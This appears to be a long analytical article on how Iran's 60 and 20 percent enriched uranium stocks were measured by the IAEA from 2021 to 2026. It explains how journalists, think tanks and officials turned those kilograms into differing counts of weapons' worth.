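Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in mid-April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that Iran's ambassador in Vienna called nuclear terrorism. The IAEA counted 2.4 kg of the material that May, according to Eurasia Review's *UN's Nuclear Watchdog Says Iran Has Failed To Explain Uranium Traces*, and USIP records that the Iranian government announced 6.5 kg in June. That is less than a sixth of an SQ. Four years later, on the day Israel attacked, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg, or 10.6 SQs.

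The table gives the mass of uranium in the 60 percent and 20 percent stocks over that period, counting only uranium held as hexafluoride. The number of SQs is the kilograms of 60 percent uranium multiplied by 0.6 and divided by 25.

| Date | 60 percent stock | SQs in the 60 percent stock | 20 percent stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2.4 kg | 0.06 | 62.8 kg |
| September 2021 | 10.0 kg | 0.2 | 84.3 kg |
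| November 2021 | 17.7 kg | 0.4 | 113.8 kg |
| February 2022 | 33.2 kg | 0.8 | 182.1 kg |
| May 2022 | 43.1 kg | 1.0 | 238.4 kg |
| August 2022 | 55.6 kg | 1.3 | 331.9 kg |
| November 2022 | 62.3 kg | 1.5 | – |
| February 2023 | 87.5 kg | 2.1 | – |
| February 2024 | 121.5 kg | 2.9 | 712.2 kg |
| May 2024 | 142.1 kg | 3.4 | 751.3 kg |
| August 2024 | 164.7 kg | 4.0 | 813.9 kg |
| October 2024 | 182.3 kg | 4.4 | 839.2 kg |
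| February 2025 | 274.8 kg | 6.6 | 606.8 kg |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 9.8 | 274.5 kg |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 10.6 | 184.1 kg |

All the kilogram figures come from the IAEA, some of them through other publications. Punja's *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns* lists the September 2021 hexafluoride total and its less enriched parts. Subtracting those parts from the total leaves 10.0 kg for the 60 percent stock. Reuters' *Iran has uranium particles enriched to near bomb grade* (2023) gives the stock for February 2023 and the increase since November. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) tabulates the figures for 2024.

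Iran took thirteen months to accumulate its first SQ. It had a second by February 2023, added less than one more over the following year, and reached about four in August 2024. Between October 2024 and June 2025 it added 258.6 kg, more than it had accumulated in the previous three and a half years.

The figures for the 60 percent stock are more certain than most numbers about Iran's program. From February 2021 the IAEA could no longer verify the whole enriched stock on any given day, and it relied on Iran's estimates for a small part. But its inspectors verified the 60 percent product themselves whenever Iran detached a cylinder of it from the centrifuges. The figure for 13 June 2025 is less certain because the IAEA based it on information from Iran, inspections up to 12 June, and how the plants had operated in the past.

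### When the stock first passed 42 kilograms

The IAEA's report of 30 May 2022 was the first to put the 60 percent stock above 42 kg, at 43.1 kg. If Iran produced at a steady rate that spring, its hexafluoride reached 41.7 kg, one SQ, at about the start of May. Albright and Burkhard had forecast the middle or end of April. The dates differ because, since the end of February, Iran had converted 60 percent gas containing about 2 kg of uranium into other forms, mostly targets, which it irradiated in the Tehran reactor. The IAEA (2022) listed this material separately from the hexafluoride. Including it moves the date to about 20 April. In 2013 people had disagreed in the same way about whether to count the uranium that Iran had sent to its fuel plant.

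News organizations then announced twice that Iran had enough uranium for a first bomb. Norman's *U.N. Says Iran Has Enough Uranium to Produce Nuclear Weapon* (2022) reported it in the Wall Street Journal in May. The Jordan Times' *Iran's enriched uranium stockpile 18 times over 2015 deal limit* (2022) was more cautious, quoting a diplomatic source who agreed that the stock now exceeded an SQ but added that Iran would lose some uranium in further enrichment and would really need more than 55 kg. In September the IAEA reported a stock of 55.6 kg, and Reuters' *Iran Has Enough Uranium Near Weapons-Grade for a Bomb, IAEA Report Shows* (2022) announced that Iran had passed the threshold. A senior diplomat had told Reuters that Iran could now produce 25 kg of uranium at 90 percent.

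Each date is defensible. In May Iran held one SQ of HEU. In September, if the diplomats were right about losses, it could have turned its stock into 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. The diplomats allowed for large losses, though. There are 33 kg of uranium-235 in 55 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and 22.5 kg in 25 kg enriched to 90 percent, so they were assuming that Iran would leave nearly a third of the uranium-235 behind. Albright and Burkhard estimate that the same step would leave a tenth behind.

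Reuters repeated the 55 kg caution in 2023, next to the 42 kg figure. The Associated Press and the BBC left it out of their reports of 31 May 2025, when it made more difference. The stock of June 2025 comes to eight weapons' worth at 55 kg per bomb and ten and a half at 42 kg.

### Who turned the kilograms into bombs

The IAEA's quarterly reports give the stock in kilograms, along with the change since the previous report. The accounts of the stock published in March 2022 (IAEA, 2022), November 2024 (IAEA, 2024), May 2025 and September 2025 don't mention SQs or a number of bombs. A companion report from September 2025 (IAEA, 2025) does mention SQs, but only in stating the one-month deadline for checking HEU, which had already passed in Iran.

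Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, also kept to kilograms in formal settings. In November 2024 he told the agency's board that both stocks had "continued to increase" (IAEA, 2024). In March 2025 he told the board that the 60 percent stock had grown to 275 kg, from 182 kg the previous quarter, and called Iran's enrichment to that level a serious concern (IAEA, 2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that he also said that day that the stock had grown by "about one full nuclear weapon's worth per month since December", and that the IAEA had found Iran had enough for six weapons. Neither count is in the statement's passage on the stock. Grossi may have given one to reporters, since he did sometimes talk about bombs. *Iran has amassed even more near weapons-grade uranium, UN watchdog says*, an Associated Press report (Liechtenstein, 2025), quotes his warning that Iran had enough for "several",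 which would have been true at any time from early 2024 onward.

Journalists and anonymous diplomats therefore did most of the public converting of the stock into weapons' worth, using a unit that the IAEA had defined. Press reports varied widely in how clearly they explained the unit. In 2023 Reuters attributed the 42 kg to "IAEA terminology" and quoted the definition, so readers could see that it described a possibility that inspectors cannot exclude. The National's *Iran nears nuclear bomb yardstick as enriched uranium stock grows* (2022) attributed its conversion to a diplomat and called the definition "a theoretical yardstick", but misstated it as 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent instead of 25 kg of uranium-235. An Associated Press report from August 2024, published by ABC News as *Iran has further increased its stockpile of uranium*, gave that month's figure of 164.7 kg without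 any conversion and said only that the material was a short technical step from weapon-grade.

By May 2025, news reports were making the conversions sound more official. Liechtenstein wrote that 42 kg was "theoretically enough" for one bomb "according to the watchdog". The German broadcaster DW used similar wording, "in theory", but didn't attribute it. Norman's *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) counted roughly ten weapons from "IAEA measures of the minimum fissile material required", although an SQ is not a minimum, as Moore explained that same year. In February 2026 a Reuters report, published by The Express Tribune as *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*, said that 440.9 kg was enough for ten weapons "according to IAEA calculations".

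These attributions hardly affect the arithmetic, since 408.6 divided by 41.7 is 9.8, but they give the result an authority it doesn't have. The IAEA does treat about 42 kg of 60 percent uranium as one SQ, but saying that it calculated ten bombs suggests that inspectors had assessed what Iran could build, when their quarterly reports gave only the amount of uranium it had.

### Where the new weapons' worth came from

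In November 2024 Iran came close to freezing its 60 percent stock at about four weapons' worth. Grossi discussed a freeze with Iranian officials in Tehran on 14 November, and two days later inspectors saw Iran begin preparing for one at Fordow and Natanz. *Iran Offers to Cap Sensitive Uranium Stock as IAEA Resolution Looms* (Murphy, 2024) reports that the offer depended on the IAEA's board not passing a resolution to censure Iran. The board passed the resolution that month. On 5 December Iran began feeding its 20 percent stock into the centrifuges that made 60 percent uranium at Fordow, in place of uranium enriched up to 5 percent.

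The same centrifuges produced far more because they started from uranium that was already much more enriched. Albright and colleagues calculate that Fordow's monthly output of 60 percent uranium rose nearly sevenfold. This enrichment also used about 112 kg a month of the 20 percent stock, while Iran was making only 12 kg a month to replace it. The 20 percent stock fell by 232.4 kg between 26 October 2024 and 8 February 2025, after growing in every reporting period since Iran started building it in 2021.

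According to news reports, the 60 percent stock grew by 92.5 kg over the same period. That amount contains 55.5 kg of uranium-235, or 2.2 SQs. The 232.4 kg that left the 20 percent stock contained 46.5 kg of uranium-235, or 1.9 SQs when counted as HEU at 25 kg to the SQ. The two stocks together therefore gained less than 0.4 SQ, about a sixth of the increase in the 60 percent stock alone.

Enrichment concentrates uranium-235 but does not create it. Most of the uranium-235 in the new 60 percent material was already in Iran's 20 percent stock in October, where the usual count of bombs did not include it. The small net gain came from less enriched uranium, which Iran was still using to make some of its 20 percent and 60 percent material. The calculation slightly overstates this gain because it treats the whole February stock as 60 percent material, although Albright and colleagues point out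 that 5.7 kg of it was enriched to far less.

Iran continued in the same way until the attacks in June. The table shows the combined count at each date, first with the 20 percent stock counted at the HEU value and then at the 75 kg value for LEU.

| SQs | October 2024 | February 2025 | May 2025 | 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent stock alone | 4.4 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Both stocks, 20 percent at 25 kg per SQ | 11.1 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
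| Both stocks, 20 percent at 75 kg per SQ | 6.6 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 11.1 |

By the usual count, Iran went from four weapons' worth to more than ten in less than eight months. If both stocks are counted at the HEU value, it already had eleven in October and then gained about one more.

The 75 kg value gives a result between those two. At that value, the 20 percent stock lost only 0.6 SQ between October and February, and the combined total rose by 1.6 SQs instead of 0.4. The extra 1.2 SQs come entirely from the threshold at 20 percent enrichment. The same 46.5 kg of uranium-235 counts as 0.6 SQ below the threshold and 1.9 SQs above it, so Iran's total rose when the material changed category.

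Under the accounting rules, the lower value is probably correct for this stock. In March 2022 the IAEA described uranium "enriched up to 20%" as LEU, and Albright and colleagues also call the stock LEU. The 25 kg value is still useful because it shows where the uranium-235 went, but it does not mean that almost nothing happened that winter.

Enriching from 20 to 60 percent brought the material much closer to weapon-grade. In the atom count that Arms Control Wonk used to explain Netanyahu's drawing, 27 atoms still have to be removed after 20 percent to reach weapon-grade, and enriching to 60 percent removes about 23 of them. Albright and colleagues described the conversion as "the near-final step of breaking out", done in front of the inspectors. The material also became easier to move and hide, because 25 kg of uranium-235 comes in 125 kg of uranium at 20 percent but only 42 kg at 60 percent.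 By the IAEA's classification, Iran had turned indirect-use material into direct-use material.

A unit that gives extra weight to enrichment should therefore show a real increase, and the IAEA's effective kilogram does. The two stocks together came to about 99 effective kilograms in October 2024 and 166 in June 2025, an increase of two-thirds. The combined SQ count at the 75 kg value rose by the same proportion, because in both units a kilogram at 60 percent happens to count nine times as much as a kilogram at 20 percent. The step in the SQ is arbitrary for uranium just above and below 20 percent, but it weights these two stocks reasonably. The 60 percent count more than doubled because it left out the 20 percent stock.

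That count also omitted uranium enriched up to 5 percent, which grew from 2,595 kg in October to 6,024 kg in June. If all of it was at 5 percent, it went from 1.7 to 4.0 SQs at the LEU value. Iran was adding to its least concentrated material while it used up the 20 percent stock.

### One weapon's worth a month

Between 8 February and 17 May 2025, the 60 percent stock grew by 133.8 kg in 98 days, or 41.5 kg a month, which is almost exactly one SQ. This matches the rate that appeared in the press on 31 May. Norman gave it as "roughly one nuclear weapon's worth a month" and attributed it to the IAEA. The BBC wrote in *Iran significantly growing uranium stockpile, warns UN nuclear agency* that "the report found" the same rate. The only monthly rate in the IAEA's quarterly report was for Fordow alone, which was making "over 34 kg" of 60 percent uranium a month, or about 0.8 SQ.

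Iran produced slightly less than one SQ a month. Of the 133.8 kg, 8.3 kg was uranium enriched to close to 5 percent. Iran had mixed it with more highly enriched leftovers at Fordow, filling a cylinder with uranium at between 20 and 60 percent, and the IAEA moved the whole cylinder into the 60 percent category. Counting those 8.3 kg as 60 percent material overstates production by nearly 0.2 SQ. Without them, Iran made about 39 kg a month at its two plants, or 0.93 SQ, so "roughly one" is still fair. The Jerusalem Post rounded more loosely in March, reporting one a month since December. Albright and colleagues put production over the last two months of that period at 35 kg a month, or 0.84 SQ.

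The phrase "one weapon's worth a month" was more misleading about where the material came from, because readers would naturally assume that Iran started from nothing each month. It correctly described how fast Iran was bringing material to 60 percent, but overstated how fast it was acquiring the uranium-235. In those 98 days the 60 percent stock gained 3.2 SQs, while the 20 percent stock lost 332.3 kg, or 2.7 SQs at the HEU value. By that measure, the two stocks together grew by one weapon's worth about every six months. If the 20 percent stock is counted at the 75 kg value instead, they grew by about 0.7 of a weapon's worth a month.

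The rate had little bearing on the first bomb, since Iran had already held an SQ of 60 percent uranium for three years. US officials estimated in May 2025 that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon in less than two weeks, according to Norman. In March 2022, when Iran had a twelfth as much 60 percent uranium, a State Department official had already put the time at as little as one week. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions, but a larger stock plainly could not shorten the time much further. Each month, Iran mainly gained the material for one more weapon after the first.

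Iran also could not have kept up the pace for long without more feed. In March, Albright and colleagues estimated that the 20 percent stock would last about six months from 8 February, or until early August. By the IAEA's June figures, Iran used a net 90.4 kg between 17 May and 13 June, and at that rate the remaining 184.1 kg would have run out around 7 August. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the IAEA based its June estimate partly on the assumption that the plants had kept running as before. Iran may have been planning for the shortage. On 12 June it told the IAEA that it would start making 20 percent uranium in a part of Fordow that had previously enriched only to 5 percent. The IAEA asked for details the same day, and Israel's attacks began the next day.

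## Why analysts find different numbers of weapons in the same stock

On 26 February 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran held 274.8 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Over the next month, four American research groups published different estimates of how many weapons this uranium could supply. Iran Watch (2025), a website run by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, counted five. Ruhe and Tobin (2025) counted six in *Iran Nuclear Tracker*, written for JINSA, a Washington think tank. *Iran's Nuclear Weapons Potential Leaps Ahead of IAEA Meeting* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, gave "nearly seven". Albright and colleagues, at the Institute for Science and International Security, counted seven. Most of the groups also published a larger total that included Iran's less enriched uranium.

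| | 60 percent stock alone | With less enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Watch | five, or "more than five" | – |
| Ruhe and Tobin | six | 10 in one month, 14 in three |
| FDD | nearly seven | at least 17 |
| Albright and colleagues | seven | over 10 in one month, 12 to 13 in two, 17 by the end of the fourth |

The 60 percent stock came to 6.6 of the IAEA's significant quantities (SQs), which can reasonably be rounded to six or "nearly seven." The counts of five and seven result from different assumptions, as does the jump from seven to 17.

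### Two meanings of 25 kilograms

Albright and colleagues allow 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium per weapon. That contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235, a tenth less than the 25 kg in an SQ.

The 274.8 kg contained about 164.9 kg of uranium-235 if all of it was at 60 percent. Dividing by 25 gives 6.6 weapons, and dividing by 22.5 gives 7.3. To get the larger number, Iran would have to enrich the stock to 90 percent without leaving any uranium-235 behind. Albright and colleagues assume that the leftover uranium would still contain 5 percent uranium-235, so that Iran could use it again, and they calculate a yield of 174 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

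Their result is easy to reproduce. They seem to have left out the 5.7 kg in the stock that was enriched to far less than 60 percent. The remaining 269.1 kg contained about 161.5 kg of uranium-235, all of which must end up in either the weapon-grade part, P, or the poorer part:

0.90 × P + 0.05 × (269.1 − P) = 161.5, so P = 174 kg.

At 25 kg each, that is 6.96 weapons, which rounds to seven. The smaller unit raises the count from 6.6 to 7.3, subtracting the losses lowers it to 7.1, and leaving out the 5.7 kg lowers it to 7.0.

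The losses are small here because only about 3 percent of the uranium-235 stays in the poorer part. In 2022 Albright and Burkhard estimated that 10 percent would stay there. At that rate the losses would exactly cancel the effect of the smaller unit, and the count would be 6.6 again. That may be one reason people rarely notice that the two 25 kg units differ.

Confusing the mass of uranium with the mass of uranium-235 in it can cause much larger errors when the uranium is not close to weapon-grade. In *Significant Quantities Rant*, a post on Arms Control Wonk, Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper (2012) complained about a White House blog post that described more than 400 kg of HEU removed from other countries as "enough for 16 nuclear bombs". Sixteen is 400 kg divided by 25 kg, the amount of uranium-235 in one significant quantity (SQ), so it would be right only if the material were pure uranium-235.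 Some of it was enriched to 30 or 40 percent. At an average of 36 percent, 400 kg would contain 144 kg of uranium-235, or fewer than six SQs.

In their other example, The Economist reported an Israeli general's view that Iran's 100 kg of 20 percent enriched uranium would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it further. That uranium contained 20 kg of uranium-235, which is less than one SQ even at the HEU value. The claim was badly wrong if the general was using SQs, but if he assumed a much smaller amount per weapon, four could follow from that assumption. The article did not give his assumptions, so readers could not tell which was the case. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues found that few commentators say how much material they allow per weapon, or for what kind of user.

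One group preferred effective kilograms, an IAEA unit that multiplies the uranium's weight by the square of its enrichment, and divided the result by 25. This gives 99 effective kilograms for the February 2025 stock, or about four weapons' worth. The count is lower because it is based on the uranium's present enrichment, whereas the other groups were mostly counting what Iran could make from it.

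Albright and colleagues wrote in one report that Iran could be sure of making "over six" explosives directly from the 60 percent uranium, at about 40 kg each, and seven after enriching it further. Because the 60 percent uranium could be used directly, they put Iran's formal breakout time at zero, although they estimated that its first 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium would take a little less than a week.

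### From seven weapons to 17

The total of 17 includes two other stocks that Iran held in February 2025: 606.8 kg of uranium enriched up to 20 percent and 3,655.4 kg enriched up to 5 percent. Albright and colleagues estimated how much weapon-grade uranium Iran could make from all three stocks if it used its two main enrichment plants for nothing else.

Analysts can count ten, 12 to 13 or 17 weapons in the same uranium, depending on whether they allow one, two or four months for enrichment. In the first month, Iran would turn the 60 percent stock into 174 kg of weapon-grade uranium and make another 82 kg, mainly from the 20 percent stock. The total is enough for ten weapons. In the second month, it would finish the 20 percent stock and use much of the 5 percent stock, which would add enough for two or almost three more. By the end of the fourth month, it would have used up all three stocks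 and have enough for 17.

A weapons total can mislead if it leaves out how long the enrichment would take. The opening paragraph of FDD's brief says that Iran had enough material for at least 17 weapons "if further enriched to weapons grade", but gives no timeline. A reader could reasonably think that all 17 were about equally close. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could have had material for the first in days but would have needed months for the last.

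The IAEA's unit gives a much lower total for the same three stocks, just under 11 SQs, when the 20 percent and 5 percent stocks are counted as LEU at 75 kg of uranium-235 per SQ. The SQ count and the Institute's count differ by less than half a weapon for the 60 percent stock alone, but by more than six for all three stocks. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) explains why with an example. One SQ of LEU at 20 percent is 375 kg of uranium, which can be further enriched to yield 79 to 80 kg of uranium at 93.5 percent, or about three SQs of HEU. An estimate that assumes the state has already enriched its LEU to weapon-grade should not use the LEU value.

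Losses also matter more for the less enriched stocks. If the least enriched stock was at 4.5 percent, as Albright and colleagues assume, the three stocks contained about 451 kg of uranium-235. Seventeen of their units contain 382.5 kg, so about 15 percent of the uranium-235 would be left over, compared with 3 percent for the 60 percent stock alone.

Including more uranium in the count also makes growth look slower. In May 2024, when the 60 percent stock was 142.1 kg, Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for almost eight weapons in one month and 13 in four. By February 2025 the 60 percent stock had nearly doubled, but the four-month total had risen by less than a third, to 17. Iran had made most of the new 60 percent uranium from its 20 percent stock, which the earlier four-month total already included.

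Ruhe and Tobin counted ten weapons in the first month and four more over the next two, and their total of 14 falls between the Institute's totals for two and four months. They also estimated that Iran could use its 20 percent stock to add at least four bombs' worth to its 60 percent stock in four to five months. That was a good forecast, since the 60 percent stock had grown by 4.0 SQs by 13 June, about four months later. But adding those four to the total of 14 would count much of the 20 percent stock twice. The 60 percent stock was worth six weapons, so the count of ten in the first month already assumes that Iran uses other uranium, and the 20 percent stock was the most accessible.

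### Whether the centrifuges are there

All of the larger totals depend on centrifuges, and analysts make different assumptions about which ones Iran would use. Albright and colleagues calculated that Iran could turn its 60 percent stock into seven weapons' worth in a little over three weeks with all the suitable advanced centrifuges at Fordow. With a smaller group of machines, the same seven would take 1.9 months. The choice of centrifuges greatly changes the count for the first month, but not the number of weapons the stock could eventually supply.

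They also included machines that Iran had installed but was not using. In February 2025, about 16,900 of Iran's 20,600 installed centrifuges were enriching uranium, which made up roughly three-quarters of its capacity. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, an Iran Watch article from June, counted only the machines in production. They still estimated a faster rate because they assumed that both main plants would work on the 60 percent stock at once. They estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week and for eight in less than two weeks.

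Both groups say these are close to the shortest possible times. Lincy and Milhollin call theirs a theoretical minimum and expect that Iran would really need longer, for instance because of technical problems. Albright and colleagues call theirs "credible, worst-case estimates". They are more cautious about the amount of uranium. They consider 25 kg per weapon conservative, since Iran might manage with less, and they leave out 2,927 kg of uranium enriched up to 2 percent and 830 kg in chemical forms other than hexafluoride. They therefore assume that Iran would work quickly, but their count of 17 may somewhat understate how many weapons it could get from the material.

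### Smaller amounts per weapon

Iran Watch's count of five weapons was the lowest of the four in early 2025, but its published method would have produced the highest. Lincy and Milhollin allow 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium per weapon, including about a fifth that they expect Iran to lose in processing. They also treat uranium enriched "up to 60%" as 54 percent enriched, because the IAEA reports only an upper limit. On these assumptions, one weapon takes 33.6 kg of the 60 percent stock, so February's 274.8 kg would be enough for eight.

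The figure of five most likely comes from Iran Watch asking whether Iran could supply an arsenal of a particular size. Lincy and Milhollin assume that Iran would want at least five warheads, the goal of its earlier weapons program. Iran Watch's March newsletter says in one place that the stock was enough for five weapons, which sounds like a total, but in another that it was enough for "more than five", which makes clear that five is a minimum.

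The June article has a similar problem. It says that Iran's 60 percent stock, by then 408.6 kg, could supply "up to eight" weapons, but at 33.6 kg each it would supply 12. Eight weapons would take 269 kg, close to the February stock, so the figure may have been left over from an earlier version. After the attacks that month, Iran Watch published a revised estimate of 12 weapons for the same 408.6 kg, and more than two dozen for all of Iran's stocks together. Anyone comparing the two articles could have thought that Iran had gained four weapons' worth of uranium during the war, but both articles used the IAEA's estimate of the stock for 17 May.

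Iran Watch's later method gives almost 23 weapons for the three stocks of February 2025, a third more than the Institute's 17. But Iran Watch assumes 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium per weapon and the Institute assumes 25 kg, so their totals are about 456 kg and 425 kg. The two groups nearly agree on how much weapon-grade uranium Iran could make, and most of their disagreement is about how much a weapon needs.

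For the 60 percent stock alone, Iran Watch's method yields less weapon-grade uranium than the Institute's, about 164 kg compared with 174 kg, because it assumes a lower enrichment. Lincy and Milhollin are right that "up to 60%" is a limit, but a discount of a tenth from that limit looks large. When inspectors measured Iran's "up to 20%" material from Fordow in 2012, they found it at 19.2 percent, only 4 percent below the limit. That was one measurement of a different product, so it does not settle how large the discount should be.

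JINSA's publications show how errors can arise when the stated amount per weapon and the weapon count come from different sources. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha 2024) equates one SQ with around 16 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. This misstates the unit, because that amount contains 14.4 kg of uranium-235, or less than 0.6 SQ. The 16 kg figure matches what would remain of Iran Watch's 20 kg after processing losses, but the SQ is meant to include those losses.

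The mistake does not seem to have affected Noronha's counts. He describes Iran's 142.1 kg of 60 percent uranium in May 2024 as at least three bombs' worth. That stock was 3.4 SQs, but at 16 kg per weapon it would have been enough for almost six bombs before losses. His totals for all stocks, eight bombs in one month and 12 in three months, practically match those Albright and colleagues calculated for that May at 25 kg per weapon. A reader who relied on the 16 kg figure would conclude that 12 bombs meant 192 kg of weapon-grade uranium, but the Institute's matching estimate implies 300 kg.

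The differences between these groups' counts do not obviously follow their policy views. Noronha wanted the United States to consider a red line backed by a credible threat of force, yet JINSA's count for February 2025 was lower than the Institute's. Iran Watch's method gives the largest numbers, but its published count at the time was the smallest.

### What US intelligence counted

The US government published fewer numbers and explained them less. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported in November 2024 that Iran's stockpile would be enough for "more than a dozen nuclear weapons" if enriched further. The phrase does not specify how much uranium each weapon would take or how long Iran would need.

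Iran's 60 percent stock was 4.4 SQs in late October 2024, so to reach "more than a dozen" weapons the office must also have counted uranium enriched to lower levels, unless it assumed far less uranium per weapon than the research groups did. Its figure agrees well with the Institute's totals of 13 for May 2024 and 17 for February 2025. This does not confirm the Institute's method, because "more than a dozen" would also fit Iran Watch's much higher count.

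By May 2025, US intelligence was again estimating a time instead of a number of weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon. Noronha records that the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had called one or two weeks realistic in July 2024.

Neither kind of estimate describes Iran's intentions. A public US assessment in 2025 stated that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons program he suspended in 2003. This is consistent with the estimates of material. Even so, official statements about weapons work had become less reassuring. In early 2024 the intelligence agencies said that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed to produce a testable device. The Congressional Research Service notes that later reports on the nuclear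 program from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in 2024 and 2025, left this sentence out. The omission is much harder to put in a headline than an increase from 12 weapons' worth to 17, but a policymaker might learn more from it about the risk of a bomb.

### The dispute over the significant quantity

Specialists have argued for decades about the size of the IAEA's unit, so it isn't a neutral way to settle these differences. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group that has long worked on nuclear weapons, argued in the 1990s that the SQ was far too large. Cochran, one of its physicists, repeated the argument in 2005, saying that the values for plutonium and HEU are not "technically valid or defensible" and that the IAEA should reduce them by a factor of about eight. He also points out that the experts who proposed the values in 1977 described them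 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA was still using them almost three decades later.

Reducing the SQ eightfold would turn the 6.6 SQs of February 2025 into about 53 without any change in Iran's uranium. None of the four research groups counted close to that many. Cochran was arguing about how small a loss inspectors should be able to detect, and inspectors have good reason to plan for the most capable adversary. An analyst estimating how many weapons a particular country would build has less reason to assume that each one would use the smallest possible amount of uranium.

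Moore raises the main objection to lower values, which is the cost of more frequent inspections. If visits increased in proportion, as he estimates for plutonium, an eightfold cut for HEU would mean a visit about every four days instead of every month. Cochran's own paper lends this objection some support, saying that limited resources and resistance from member states already keep inspections less frequent than the IAEA's goals require. Stricter goals might only widen the gap between the rules and what inspectors do.

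The proportion probably does not hold everywhere. It makes most sense for a plant that handles material at a steady rate, because a smaller SQ would pass through in less time. Iran's 60 percent stock already contained several SQs, and the deadline for checking it depended on how quickly Iran could turn HEU into weapon parts. For that stock, a smaller SQ would mainly require more precise accounting, because inspectors would have to detect a smaller loss. In February 2025, one SQ was about 15 percent of the uranium-235 in the stock, and an eighth of an SQ would have been about 2 percent.

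Moore thinks the values are worth reconsidering despite the cost. If a state could remove enough material for a weapon without the IAEA detecting it, he writes, there is an arguable "hole" in the system, and the IAEA should adjust the values if the risk becomes too great. He cites a 2016 review in *The Nonproliferation Review*, in which Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the SQ values for different materials with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the IAEA may be too lenient with some materials and unnecessarily strict with others. If so, it could pay for closer checks on the first group by relaxing its checks on the second, which makes cost a weaker objection to adjusting selected values than to lowering all of them at once.

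Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues find the NRDC's case for lower values convincing, at least in some contexts, but still defend the SQ as a public reference point because governments have agreed on it and it does not depend on anyone's opinion of a particular country's engineers. They add that a White House official would find it much easier to get approval for the IAEA's number than for an estimate from the government's own weapons specialists. This is a good argument for using one unit consistently, even if the unit is too large. Changing the amount per weapon changes every count by the same factor, so it does not affect the trend. The 60 percent stock nearly doubled between May 2024 and February 2025 whether one weapon takes 25 kg, 20 kg or an eighth of an SQ. Adding or removing a stock changes both the counts and the trend.

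### The choices behind a count

The table shows how much each choice changes the result for February 2025. The rows on the amount per weapon, the enrichment level and the losses cover only the 60 percent stock, and every count in the losses row uses 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium per weapon.

| Choice | Assumptions | Resulting count |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per weapon, before losses | 25 kg of uranium-235 (the SQ) | 6.6 |
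| | 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium (Albright and colleagues) | 7.3 |
| | 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium (Lincy and Milhollin) | 9.2 |
| Meaning of "up to 60%", in SQs | 60 percent | 6.6 |
| | 54 percent (Lincy and Milhollin) | 5.9 |
| Losses in further enrichment | None | 7.3 |
| | Poorer part left at 5 percent (Albright and colleagues) | 7.1 |
| | Nearly a third of the uranium-235, as diplomats assumed in 2022 | 5.0 |
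| Stocks included | 60 percent stock only (Albright and colleagues) | 7 |
| | 60, 20 and 5 percent stocks (Albright and colleagues) | 17 |
| Time allowed, all three stocks | One month | over 10 |
| | Two months | 12 to 13 |
| | Four months | 17 |
| Whether the equipment exists | Both main enrichment plants work | 17 |
| | No enrichment is possible, so only the 60 percent stock counts | over 6 |

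## The count in the public case for the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Announcing the start of Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June 2025, Prime Minister Netanyahu (2025) said in *Operation Rising Lion* that Iran had produced enough highly enriched uranium for "nine atom bombs -- nine". The IAEA's latest figure, 408.6 kg at 60 percent, came to 9.8 SQs, so nine was that count rounded down. Early in March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began a second, larger attack, an American negotiator put the number of bombs at 11.

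### Nine bombs, then eleven

Netanyahu also said in the address that in recent months Iran had taken unprecedented steps to turn the uranium into weapons and, in The Jerusalem Post's text, that it could develop a weapon "in a very short time". *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) quotes his estimate of that time as a year, or perhaps "a few months, less than a year". He therefore distinguished the material, which he said Iran already had, from a weapon, which it still had to build. Listeners could check his count against the IAEA's kilograms, which newspapers had printed two weeks earlier, but they could not check his claim about weaponization, which rested on intelligence.

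In *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*, Israel's formal explanation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Meron said that Iran's nuclear and missile sites posed "an existential and imminent threat to Israel". A count of weapons' worth supports "existential" better than "imminent", because nine bombs could do far more damage than one, but the uranium added since 2022 had hardly brought the first bomb closer.

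The count of 11 came out of failed negotiations. On 26 February 2026 President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff and son-in-law Jared Kushner met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, for a third round of talks, and the attack began less than 48 hours later. Witkoff then described the talks on Fox News, in what Washington Examiner's *Witkoff says Iran boasted it had enough enriched fuel* calls his first interview since the strikes. He said that at the first meeting the Iranian negotiators told him "with no shame" that they controlled 460 kg of 60 percent uranium and knew it "could make 11 nuclear bombs". Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on 'inalienable right'* quotes more of his account, which moves in a few sentences from uranium to deliverable weapons and ends with Iran in a position where it "could deliver 11 nuclear bombs".

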